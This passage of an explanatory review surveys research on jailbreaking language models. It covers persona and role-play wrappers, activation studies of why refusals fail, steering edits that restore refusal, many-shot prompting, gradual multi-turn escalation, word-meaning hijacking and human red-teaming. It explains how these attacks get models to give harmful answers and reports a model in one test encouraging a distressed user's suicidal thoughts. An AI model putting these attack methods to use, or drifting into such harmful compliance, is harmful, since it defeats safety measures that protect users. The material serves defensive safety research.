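The researchers then automated the method, using a second model to write the prompts. With 20 attempts per question, GPT-4.1-mini answered all 40 questions at least once and GPT-4o-mini answered 39. The model writing the prompts refused every time to help with the remaining question, so that result does not show that GPT-4o-mini resisted.

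Collu and colleagues tried only two questions on the newest models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, asking each model each question 20 times. Gemini answered one question 17 times and the other all 20 times. DeepSeek answered one all 20 times and the other 15 times. In the remaining five attempts, DeepSeek displayed the dangerous information and then replaced it with a refusal, apparently because of a separate filter.

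The repeated attempts show that the models were reliably vulnerable to the method on those two questions, but not how many other questions it would work on. If the method worked on only 23% of all such questions, two chosen at random would still both succeed about 5% of the time (0.23²). For 40 randomly chosen questions to have the same 5% chance of all succeeding, the method would have to work on about 93% of such questions. The two questions also left out hate speech, the category that the GPT models resisted most.

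### When a model stops refusing but doesn't help

A persona can remove nearly all of a model's refusals without making it give many more harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues showed this with an automated search that started from 35 character descriptions from novels and films. Over 40 rounds, the search varied the descriptions and kept those that led to the fewest refusals. The resulting personas were not tied to any particular harmful request, and the researchers tested them on prompts not used in the search.

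On AdvBench, adding a persona nearly eliminated refusals but barely increased harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, while its harmful answers rose from 4.8% to 5.0%. GPT-4o's refusals fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, while its harmful answers rose from 3.7% to 4.4%. On a second test set, which contained ready-made jailbreak prompts, harmful answers rose somewhat more, from 22.5% to 28.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 25.7% to 33.5% for GPT-4o.

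The personas had a larger effect when combined with other techniques. Adding one to the persuasive version of the AdvBench requests raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 54.6% to 71.2%. Zhang and colleagues think the persona weakens refusal in general, which makes it easier for another technique to elicit harmful content.

Zhang and colleagues report that personas cut refusals by 50 to 70% across several models, but the effect varied widely. A persona developed on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals on AdvBench to 1.5% on GPT-4o and 24.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 99.6% to 87.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal rates alone can also be misleading, because on AdvBench the personas removed almost every refusal on the two GPT models but raised the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point.

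### Personas that strengthen refusal

A persona can also make a model refuse more. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the role of a "Safety Monitor", its refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A much shorter description of the role raised the rate by 8.9 percentage points, about half as much. Hu and colleagues suggest that the role strengthened refusal behaviour the model had already learned in safety training.

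This explanation fits their results on other models. In a broader comparison, expert personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 19.0% to 29.1% and left Mistral 7B's at 68.4%. Two reasoning models trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 refused no requests with or without the persona. Their training had apparently removed the refusal behaviour that the persona was supposed to strengthen.

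Personas can also reduce accuracy. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, expert personas lowered the score from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and to 66.3% in their longest. The safety tests counted only refusals of harmful prompts, so they don't measure how often the Safety Monitor would refuse a harmless request.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar defence, adding a reminder to the system prompt that the assistant knew right from wrong and would not easily adopt a bad persona. Its effect depended heavily on the model and the attack. With their evolved persona in place, the reminder raised refusals on AdvBench from 0.8% to 48.5% for GPT-4o, but only from 1.3% to 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini. On the test set of ready-made jailbreak prompts, GPT-4o's refusals rose to only 18.8%.

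### Why ordinary role-play outlasts open orders

A prompt that openly tells a model to ignore its rules is fairly easy to train against. Such prompts have few innocent uses, so developers can train a model to reject them with little effect on other users. Popular versions also spread in public, where developers can collect them. GPT-3.5's refusal to add 1 and 1 inside the old prompts suggests that OpenAI took roughly this approach.

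Ordinary role-play has no such obvious marker. Shen and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts are hard to separate automatically from harmless role-play because the two are similar in meaning. A developer could train a model to refuse more role-play, but that would make it worse at games and fiction. Claude v1.3, for example, refused even a harmless request inside role-play prompts.

Collu and colleagues found that models playing a character tended to drop the role when a user asked for something explicitly harmful, which suggests that they still respond to the content of the request during role-play. A persona with an apparent reason to discuss the subject avoids some of the obvious warning signs.

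Some evidence on this question comes from *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which, despite its title, measured changes in personality, not harmful answers. The researchers gave each model a personality through the system prompt, then used user messages to push it towards the opposite one. Before and after these messages, the model answered a questionnaire that scored five traits, such as agreeableness, from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the change into a percentage of the largest possible shift, so if the attack aimed to lower a trait and its score fell from 5 to 3, the result would be 50%.

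On GPT-4o, an open, DAN-style order to change character scored 0%, while a nested fictional scene scored 47%. The order was also weaker than the scene on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 32% compared with 48%. But it still worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, where it scored 62%, 81% and 92%, higher than the scene on each. The difference between models may reflect how much their developers trained them against this kind of prompt, though the study doesn't test that.

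*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides more direct evidence by counting harmful answers after strengthening refusal inside a model. After this change, role-play succeeded in 30.0% of cases, fictional framing in 16.5%, and jailbreaks that demanded an agreeable opening in 5.0%. In role-play, the model still returned to its character as it wrote, which led it back towards the harmful answer. Role-play was also the strongest of six techniques in a human-rated comparison, described later with image jailbreaks.

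## What happens inside a model when role-play removes a refusal?

A model that answers a harmful request in role-play may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. The second is plausible because harmfulness and refusal seem to have separate directions in the model's activations. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it by measuring those activations at the request and just before the answer, with and without a role-play wrapper.

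### The same requests with and without role-play

The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both public test sets, and tested each alongside a harmless counterpart. If lemonade recipes were forbidden, for example, the counterpart to a request for one might be a request for a recipe for a cake to serve with lemonade. Subtracting the model's activations for one request from those for the other removes much of what they share, so the difference should mostly reflect harm rather than topic or format.

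Both versions were placed in four role-play wrappers, which presented the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a simulated attack to test an organisation's defences, or a historical case study. All four give the model a professional reason to answer instead of asking it to play an unrestricted character like DAN. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

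The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set. Inside the wrappers, they refused an average of 0 to 10.4% of requests. Qwen3 had the largest drop, from refusing 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests to refusing none in any wrapper.

In this comparison, the plain requests to Llama and the two Qwen models came with a short system prompt calling the model a helpful assistant, but the wrapped requests did not. Some of the drop in refusals could therefore come from losing the system prompt. It probably isn't the main cause, because Gemma's refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition, since its template doesn't accept one. A later experiment on the parts of the wrapper treated the system prompt the same way throughout and also found a large drop.

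### How much of the harm signal survives

For each model and wrapper, the researchers kept only the requests that the model refused when asked plainly. They divided these into requests where the wrapper removed the refusal and requests where the model still refused. Within each group, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Doing this for the plain requests gave a reference arrow, r. Doing it for the wrapped requests gave a second arrow, d. The projection score compares them:

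score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the reference arrow is as strong as it was without role-play, and a score of 0 means none remains.

Suppose the reference arrow at the request is (4, 0) and the wrapped arrow is (3.1, 0.8). The score is (3.1 × 4 + 0.8 × 0) / 4² = 12.4 / 16 = 0.775, so most of the signal remains. Now suppose the reference arrow is also (4, 0) where the answer begins, but the wrapped arrow there is (0.5, 1). The score is then 2 / 16 = 0.125.

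The real scores were similar. The table gives averages for AdvBench over the last quarter of each model's layers. Qwen3 is missing because it never refused inside a wrapper, so there was no second group to compare.

| Model | At the request, refusal removed | At the request, refusal kept | Where the answer begins, refusal removed | Where the answer begins, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
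| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The score at the request is about the same whether or not the role-play wrapper removes the refusal. At the start of the answer, the score is two to three times as high when the model still refuses as when it doesn't. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where scores were 0.79 to 0.85 at the request and 0.17 to 0.25 at the start of the answer when the wrapper removed the refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is the proposed link between registering harm and refusing.

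A low score can mean that the wrapped arrow is shorter than the reference, points in a different direction, or both. For example, the arrow (0.5, 1) is 28% as long as (4, 0) and points 63 degrees away from it. Llama's real arrow where the answer begins was on average 29% as long as its reference and pointed about 62 degrees away. The shortening was more closely linked to lost refusals than the change in direction was. When the wrapper worked, the arrow was shorter relative to the reference in all 20 comparisons of the two groups, but further from the reference direction in only 13.

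The two positions differ partly because a token's activation can depend only on text that comes before it. The wrapper's answering instructions come after the request, so they cannot change the activations there. The persona and scenario come at least partly before the request and could have weakened the signal there, but mostly did not. Comparing successful and unsuccessful role-play at the start of the answer is therefore more informative.

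Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) observed in *Knowing-but-Doing* that models in role-play could acknowledge a safety risk in their written reasoning and still give a harmful answer. They analyse this as moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse themselves from their own moral standards. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests even with its thinking mode on. That rate is not directly comparable with the rate for thinking off, because the tests allowed longer outputs with thinking on.

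### What the persona, scenario and answering instructions contribute

Chowdhury and colleagues tried every combination of the wrapper's three parts to find out which part matters. The persona defines who is answering, the scenario presents the request as part of a situation, and the answering instructions set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The table shows averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both test sets and all four wrappers. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

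| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Answering instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and answering instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and answering instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part of the wrapper had a fairly small effect on its own. The complete wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers by 66 percentage points, while the separate effects add up to about 22. The persona added less than 4 points alone and 31 when the scenario was already present. Testing only persona names or job titles could therefore miss most of role-play's effect.

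The table also supports the earlier finding that fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful help. Adding the scenario to either the persona or the answering instructions gave a refusal rate of about 24%, but the version with answering instructions produced 15 percentage points more harmful answers. Instructions about the task and format may make answers more useful when the model doesn't refuse.

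Some of the finer comparisons depend on uncertain judgements. When Qwen3 is included, the judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the results with every uncertain or unclassified answer counted in whichever way would change them most. Adding the scenario to the answering instructions would still increase harmful answers, as would adding the instructions to the scenario. But the effect of adding the persona to both could range from a 26.5-point decrease to a 46.3-point increase, compared with the original estimate of a 12.4-point increase. The errors are unlikely to all lean the same way, but even the claim that the parts work better together than separately depends on the judges being broadly right.

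### Edits that restore refusal

If the model fails to refuse partly because the signal is weaker where the answer begins, strengthening that signal should bring refusals back. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding the missing difference to the model's activations at the tokens that introduce the answer. In the example with small vectors, the wrapper reduces the average difference to (0.5, 1), compared with the reference of (4, 0). Adding (3.5, −1) to the activation of every harmful request restores it to (4, 0). The wrapper stays in the prompt, and nothing else in the model changes.

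On AdvBench, the best version of this edit made Llama refuse 100% of the requests it had answered inside each wrapper. Depending on the wrapper, Gemma refused 92.3% to 100% and Qwen2.5 refused 71.1% to 100%. The reverse edit, which removes the reference direction from plain harmful requests, stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Activations just before the answer can therefore control refusal in these models.

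These figures are the best results from a search over layers and edit strengths, and the researchers built and tested each edit on the same requests. The most effective edits were 1.5 to 3 times as large as the measured difference. The results show that a strong enough edit can restore refusal, but not that the missing signal is the only reason refusal failed. The edit worked less consistently on Qwen3, where it increased refusals by 99.2 percentage points in the simulated-attack wrapper but by only 0.2 in the military one.

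In a stricter test, the researchers chose the settings on one set of requests and kept them fixed for 258 others, although most of these had appeared in earlier parts of the project. This time, they shifted the activations towards their average when a particular part of the wrapper was absent. With no persona in the prompt, undoing the scenario's effect reduced the rate of harmful answers by amounts ranging from 13.2 percentage points in Qwen3 to 71.7 in Gemma. Undoing the effect of the answering instructions reduced it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. With the persona present, the results were much less consistent, and undoing the scenario's effect made almost no difference in Qwen3.

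The edits also made some models refuse harmless requests. Undoing the scenario raised these refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. That edit seems to have made both models more likely to refuse in general, rather than better at acting on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

A narrower edit on Llama looked more selective. The researchers replaced the output of three attention heads in layer 15, which combine information from different tokens, with their output for the same prompt without the scenario. This cut harmful answers by 56.2 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4. But Llama's answers to harmless requests were already poor with that prompt: only 14.3% were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. We therefore cannot tell from this test whether the edit would preserve good answers.

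It is also unclear what those heads do. One idea was that they respond to whether the prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or analyse it. Copying their output between prompts with these two instructions changed how often Llama gave harmful answers. But copying it between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed that rate, by up to 25 points, so the heads may be responding partly to wording.

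### Steering a model towards compliance

Role-play prompts change many things in a model at once. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tried to isolate one of them by steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards a "compliant" persona, without any role-play in the prompt. They gave each model instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite, and used the difference between its average activations in the two cases as the steering direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

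Llama's refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of its answers were incoherent or otherwise broken. The table shows how Zhong and Li classified the answers, including those given when they removed the compliant direction again at the same layer or a later one. As a control, they also removed a random direction.

| Edit | Refused | Answered the request | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
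| Steered towards compliance at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Steered, then direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Steered, then direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Steered, then direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Steered, then random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The many broken answers suggest that the push may have moved the activations outside the range the model normally uses, so the result is weak evidence about what an ordinary prompt does.

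The return to 96.8% is also less striking than it looks. If x is the original activation and v is the compliant direction with length 1, steering turns x into x + αv. Removing v immediately afterwards gives

(x + αv) − [(x + αv) · v]v = x − (x · v)v

The α has disappeared, so the second edit removes the first completely. The result is the same as removing the compliant direction from an unsteered model. It shows that Llama can refuse without any activation in that direction at layer 20, but the return of refusals was to be expected.

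Removing the compliant direction at layer 22 is a better test, because layers 21 and 22 have already processed the steered activations. Refusals still rose to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when Zhong and Li removed a random direction at the same layer. By layer 24, removing the compliant direction restored only about half of the refusals. This suggests the steering continues to act through the same direction for a few layers and then spreads into other parts of the activations.

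Qwen2.5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Steering cut its refusals from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing the compliant direction at layer 22 raised them to 75.7%. A quarter of the model's answers were already broken before steering, which makes its results harder to interpret.

Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction directly. When they added it at layer 14, before the compliant push at layer 20, Llama's refusal rate was only 2.6%. When they added it at layers 22 and 24, after the push, the rate rose to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal under the compliant persona, but the persona stops it from expressing that refusal later in the network. Their design partly guarantees this result, because they always applied the push at layer 20, so it could only interfere with refusal from that layer on. The experiment shows that a late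 push can override an earlier refusal signal, but not that role-play prompts act at the same depth.

The compliant direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites. A large enough push along the compliant direction would still weaken refusal directly to some extent, but probably not enough to explain the whole effect.

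### How far a model is from its usual character

A persona might change traits other than compliance. *The Assistant Axis* measures more broadly how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant it normally plays. The researchers instructed the three open models from their persona-modulation tests to play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers by asking 240 questions under each of five system prompts. They discarded answers that did not express the role well enough and averaged the activations over the rest.

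The axis runs from the average of these roles to the average for the model's default assistant:

axis = average for the default assistant − average for the roles

The researchers found a similar direction without labelling which answers came from the default assistant. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were near one end of the main direction, and characters such as ghost and bard were near the other. In all three models, the roles fell in a very similar order and the default assistant was close to the consultant's end. A base version of Gemma had almost the same directions, so it probably learned this range of characters in pretraining. Later training seems to have placed the assistant at one end.

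Steering the models slightly away from the assistant end of the axis made them more willing to adopt other identities fully, and steering them further often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Steering in either direction also changed how often persona jailbreaks worked, and steering towards the assistant made the models behave more safely.

Models can move along this axis even when nobody assigns them a role. Coding, practical instructions and other well-defined tasks kept them near their default character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own inner workings, often moved them away from it. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress, drifted further from its default character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

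The researchers reduced this drift by limiting how far activations could move along the axis, a method they call activation capping. Suppose an activation's position on the axis is normally at least 2. If it falls to 0.5, capping adds 1.5 to bring it back to 2, but if it is at 3, capping leaves it alone. Ordinary steering would push it in both cases. Capping reduced harmful or bizarre answers, both in conversations that caused drift and in response to persona jailbreaks, without reducing measured ability. It also reduced the harmful behaviour in the conversation about suicide. Because changing the position on the axis changed the model's answers, the drift appears to help cause the harmful ones.

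### Why a refusal can turn back into an answer

Most of these measurements concern whether the model starts to refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* shows why this may not be enough in role-play. Its main experiments use Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Role-play succeeded on 81.5% of requests before the researchers strengthened refusal and on 30.0% afterwards.

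After the edit, 169 of 200 answers began with a refusal or disclaimer, compared with 13 before it. In 28 of the 200, the model changed course, going back into character and starting to comply. Pushing harder towards refusal made the text degenerate.

The researchers then looked for a separate persona direction by measuring what the role-play wrapper added to the model's activations on harmful requests. At a single layer, strengthening refusal alone cut the jailbreak success rate from 81.5% to 38.0%, while suppressing the persona alone cut it only to 79.5%. Doing both cut it to 17.5%, so suppressing the persona helped much more when refusal was also strengthened.

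The results were mixed on Mistral 7B, a more conventional model with attention. Strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play from 63.5% to 78.0%. In another test, strengthening refusal and removing the persona together lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0%. Against a different and stronger persona attack, the two edits together cut the success rate from 97.0% to 5.0% in a single run. Strengthening refusal alone left it at 77.0%, and removing the persona alone left it at 96.0%.

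The two edits worked together on Mistral only when the researchers took both directions from an attention layer's own output. Each layer adds its output to a running total of the earlier layers' outputs. In this total, the persona and refusal directions for the stronger attack had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so removing the persona direction would also remove 0.76², or about 58%, of a push towards refusal. In the attention layer's own output, the similarity was −0.02, so removing the persona direction would remove almost none of that push. When the researchers applied both edits to the running total, the attack succeeded every time.

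The method did not transfer to two models with other designs, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, and failed differently on each. The researchers treat it as a model-specific repair that has to be tuned each time.

### Do these findings agree?

Chowdhury and colleagues emphasise the position in the text, while Zhong and Li emphasise the depth in the network. They can both be right, because every activation belongs to both a token and a layer. Information about the request's harm has to move from the request to the place where the answer begins, and up through the layers, before it can affect the answer's first word. Role-play could interfere anywhere along the way.

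The low scores where the answer begins are averages over the last quarter of the layers, so they cannot show where this happens. They could be low because the harm signal never arrived or because an earlier layer had suppressed it. The edits are more informative. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, edits restored refusal best at layer 10 on AdvBench, and the influential attention heads were in layers 12 and 15. Zhong and Li restored refusal most strongly at layers 20 to 22, at or just after the point where they had applied their own push.

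This difference suggests that steering towards compliance does not closely reproduce the effect of a role-play prompt. Strengthening the refusal signal at layer 14 had almost no effect under steering, whereas a push at layer 10 restored every refusal under real role-play. If role-play mainly worked by blocking refusal after layer 20, the push at layer 10 should also have failed, unless it was strong enough to overcome the block. The two pushes differed in size and direction, so this is not a clean test, but it is evidence against the idea that role-play usually removes refusal in the late layers.

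The studies also use "persona" to mean different things. Chowdhury and colleagues use it for a piece of text, which had little effect by itself. Zhong and Li use it for a tendency to comply, and *The Assistant Axis* uses it for a position relative to the model's default character. In Zhong and Li's two models, the compliant direction was almost at right angles to a version of the assistant axis, with cosine similarities of 0.10 and 0.13. So a model could become more compliant without becoming much less like an assistant, or the reverse. This fits the four professional wrappers, since an analyst writing a report is much closer to the default assistant than a ghost or a bard.

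Together, the studies support the more limited conclusion that role-play can remove a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and that changing the activations before or during the answer can restore the refusal. They do not identify a single mechanism common to all role-play. The results on Falcon-Mamba also show that the effect can continue after the first words, which measurements taken just before the answer would miss. In their stricter tests, Chowdhury and colleagues judged only the first 256 tokens of each answer, so they may also have missed some answers that began with a refusal but later gave harmful help.

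### How far results from small open models reach

These experiments require access to a model's activations, so the researchers used models whose weights anyone can download. Most had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. The exact layers, heads and directions will probably differ in other models, as they did among these.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found some support for the broader pattern outside their main experiments. For three of their models, they generated role-play prompts automatically instead of writing them by hand. For 46% to 62% of requests, at least one of three prompts turned a refusal into harmful help. In those cases, the harm signal was again strong at the request and weak where the answer began.

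They also tested Llama 3.1 70B with the simulated-attack wrapper. Its harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and its scores showed the same pattern as in the smaller models. But it still refused 64.8% of the wrapped requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refusal rates come from different scoring methods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Models with the same internal pattern can therefore fail at very different rates, and neither the scores nor the edits can predict how often role-play will get a much larger model to answer harmful requests.

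## How do long conversations and long prompts weaken refusal?

Role-play can change a model's answer within one short message. With longer inputs, an attacker can also fill a prompt with hundreds of examples of an assistant complying, approach a forbidden request in small steps over a conversation, or use the surrounding text to give an innocent word a forbidden meaning. These methods don't need a persona, although *The Assistant Axis* showed that long conversations can also move a model away from its usual character.

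### Many examples in one prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that in-context learning can also teach a model to stop refusing. The prompts contained an invented conversation in which an assistant answered one forbidden question after another, followed by the real request.

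On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, give harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. All of these models date from 2023. The basic version of the attack needs a programming interface, because chat sites don't let users insert invented turns.

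Anil and colleagues found that the effect followed a power law:

loss = Cn^(−α) + K

The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer, so a lower loss means the answer is more likely. Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly the loss falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches.

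In a simplified example, C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 and only one harmful answer is possible, so the probability of that answer is e^(−loss).

| Examples in the prompt | Loss | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the loss. A tester who tried four examples would see almost only refusals, even though the loss had already halved. This is why the researchers measured the loss as well as counting harmful answers.

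The same kind of curve appeared when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering general-knowledge questions. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also learned faster from harmful examples. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking uses an ability that developers want their models to have, which would make it hard to remove.

### What safety training does to the curve

When K is 0, plotting the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of n gives a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. Safety training could raise the line, flatten it, or both. If C doubles to 16 in the example, the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to bring the loss down to 1. If α is halved to 0.25 instead, they need 4,096. If α were 0, adding examples would have no effect.

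Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not flatten the slope. Training on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples had the same result in tests with up to 30. The model became safer against short prompts, but each added example still made a harmful answer more likely. They note that a high enough intercept might protect a model that can read only a limited amount of text, but an attacker can lower it again by adding another kind of jailbreak.

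Adding a warning before and after the prompt worked much better. With 205 examples in the prompt, it cut the attack's success rate on one category of requests from 61% to 2%. The researchers did not measure whether the warning made the model less useful.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. In half of the many-shot prompts, the invented conversation used made-up labels for the user and assistant instead of the model's own template markers. An attacker would have to use such labels if the developer removed the real markers from users' messages. Ackerman and Panickssery think these labels explain why their training worked better than Anil and colleagues'.

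Training raised the share of appropriate answers on one test set from about 55% to 98% when the prompt contained 48 harmful examples. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned a harmless task from examples just as well.

On three of the four test sets, the slope became flat or reversed. On the fourth, more examples still made harmful answers more likely, though more slowly. The researchers estimated that jailbreaks would start working again on that set at about 256 examples. That would take around 32,000 tokens, which is four times their 8,192-token limit but far fewer than the 128,000 that Llama 3.1 models can read. The training may therefore have only delayed the failure on that set, as in Anil and colleagues' experiments.

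### Do the examples have to be harmful?

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the prompt mattered more than the content of the examples in it. The study tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Harmless questions and answers weakened refusal about as much as harmful ones did, and in Llama models they often weakened it more. Even meaningless filler text had an effect. These results fit poorly with the explanation that the model copies a pattern of compliance, since the content of the examples should then matter.

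Pattern copying cannot explain why filler works. Mismatched generalisation might, since developers often train refusal on short conversations, and refusal may become unreliable in a very long prompt. But Kim and colleagues' main tests also included an instruction meant to weaken refusal, and the models mostly resisted when a safe instruction replaced it. The extra length may therefore have made the models more susceptible to the weakening instruction, rather than more willing to answer a plain request.

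Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Anil and colleagues tested requests involving deception after removing every example of deception from the prompt. Examples from a wide range of other harmful topics still worked, but examples about discrimination alone did not. If only length mattered, both should have worked. Kim and colleagues found no such benefit from variety. They suggest the results may differ because they used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new examples.

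### Small steps in a conversation

An attacker can also get the model to produce the pattern. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden request. The six-message conversation about summer drinks, lemon and sugar works this way. The model might refuse to give the quantities for lemonade in a new chat, but after five answers about the ingredients, a sixth answer is a natural continuation. A filter that checks each message separately may also find nothing wrong with any of them.

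In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) made each request only slightly more harmful than the last and built on the model's previous answers. The name comes from a persuasion technique in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. *Foot In The Door* (2024), a separate study, explains the technique with self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A person who has just helped may come to see themselves as cooperative. The technique may work on a language model without anything like a self-image, because a record of cooperation in the text already makes more cooperation a likely continuation.

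Published success rates for these attacks depend heavily on the judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests and compared each attack's usual judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. On GPT-4o, the success rate of foot-in-the-door fell from 86.8% to 17.6% under the stricter rule, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. A conversation that moves in small steps can easily end with an answer that is related to the harmful request but doesn't fulfil it, and a lenient judge may still count that as a success.

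### An innocent word with a new meaning

Context can also hide a request by changing what a word means. If a text describes squeezing lemons into an umbrella, adding sugar and serving the umbrella with ice, a reader will soon work out that "umbrella" means a drink. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* to make harmful requests that never contained the harmful word.

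To find out how Llama 3 8B interpreted the innocent word, they took the word's activation at each layer, inserted it into a separate prompt that made the model repeat a word, and checked which word came out. On average over 29 requests, activations from early layers tended to produce the innocent word, while those from later layers tended to produce the harmful one. At layer 12 of 32, where the refusal direction controls refusal best, the word still had its innocent meaning.

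One possible explanation is that the model determines whether to refuse before it has fully processed the request's meaning. This failure would differ from the one in role-play, where the signal of harm was already strong at the request. But the layer where researchers can best control refusal may not be the layer where the model normally determines whether to refuse.

Yona and colleagues also suggest that the word may end up with a mixture of both meanings that is harmful enough to shape the answer but not to trigger a refusal. Their results on Gemma 3 27B offer some support for this, since a single sentence of context could produce harmful answers but more sentences led to more refusals. That is the opposite of many-shot jailbreaking, where more examples help the attacker. The Gemma evidence isn't decisive, because the extra sentences might instead have caused refusals by making the harmful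 meaning appear at an earlier layer.

The method scored 75% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 28% when the researchers asked directly. It scored 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on o1. These scores also reflect how specific and convincing the answers were, so they are not simply success rates. Like GPT-3.5 Turbo with encoded requests, the smallest Gemma models failed to interpret the disguise and answered as if the innocent word had its usual meaning.

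### People who jailbreak over several turns

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three testers independently tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request with no limit on messages. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

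The researchers compared the testers with six automated single-turn attacks, and counted a request as answered if any of the six succeeded. On the three defences where this comparison was possible, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. The testers' successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence, and 91.62% of them used more than one turn.

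These results show that resisting automated single-turn attacks did not make the models safe against determined people. We can't tell whether the extra turns were the reason, because the human attackers also had different skills from the programs and could send as many messages as they liked in the time available. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

### Reasoning models as attackers

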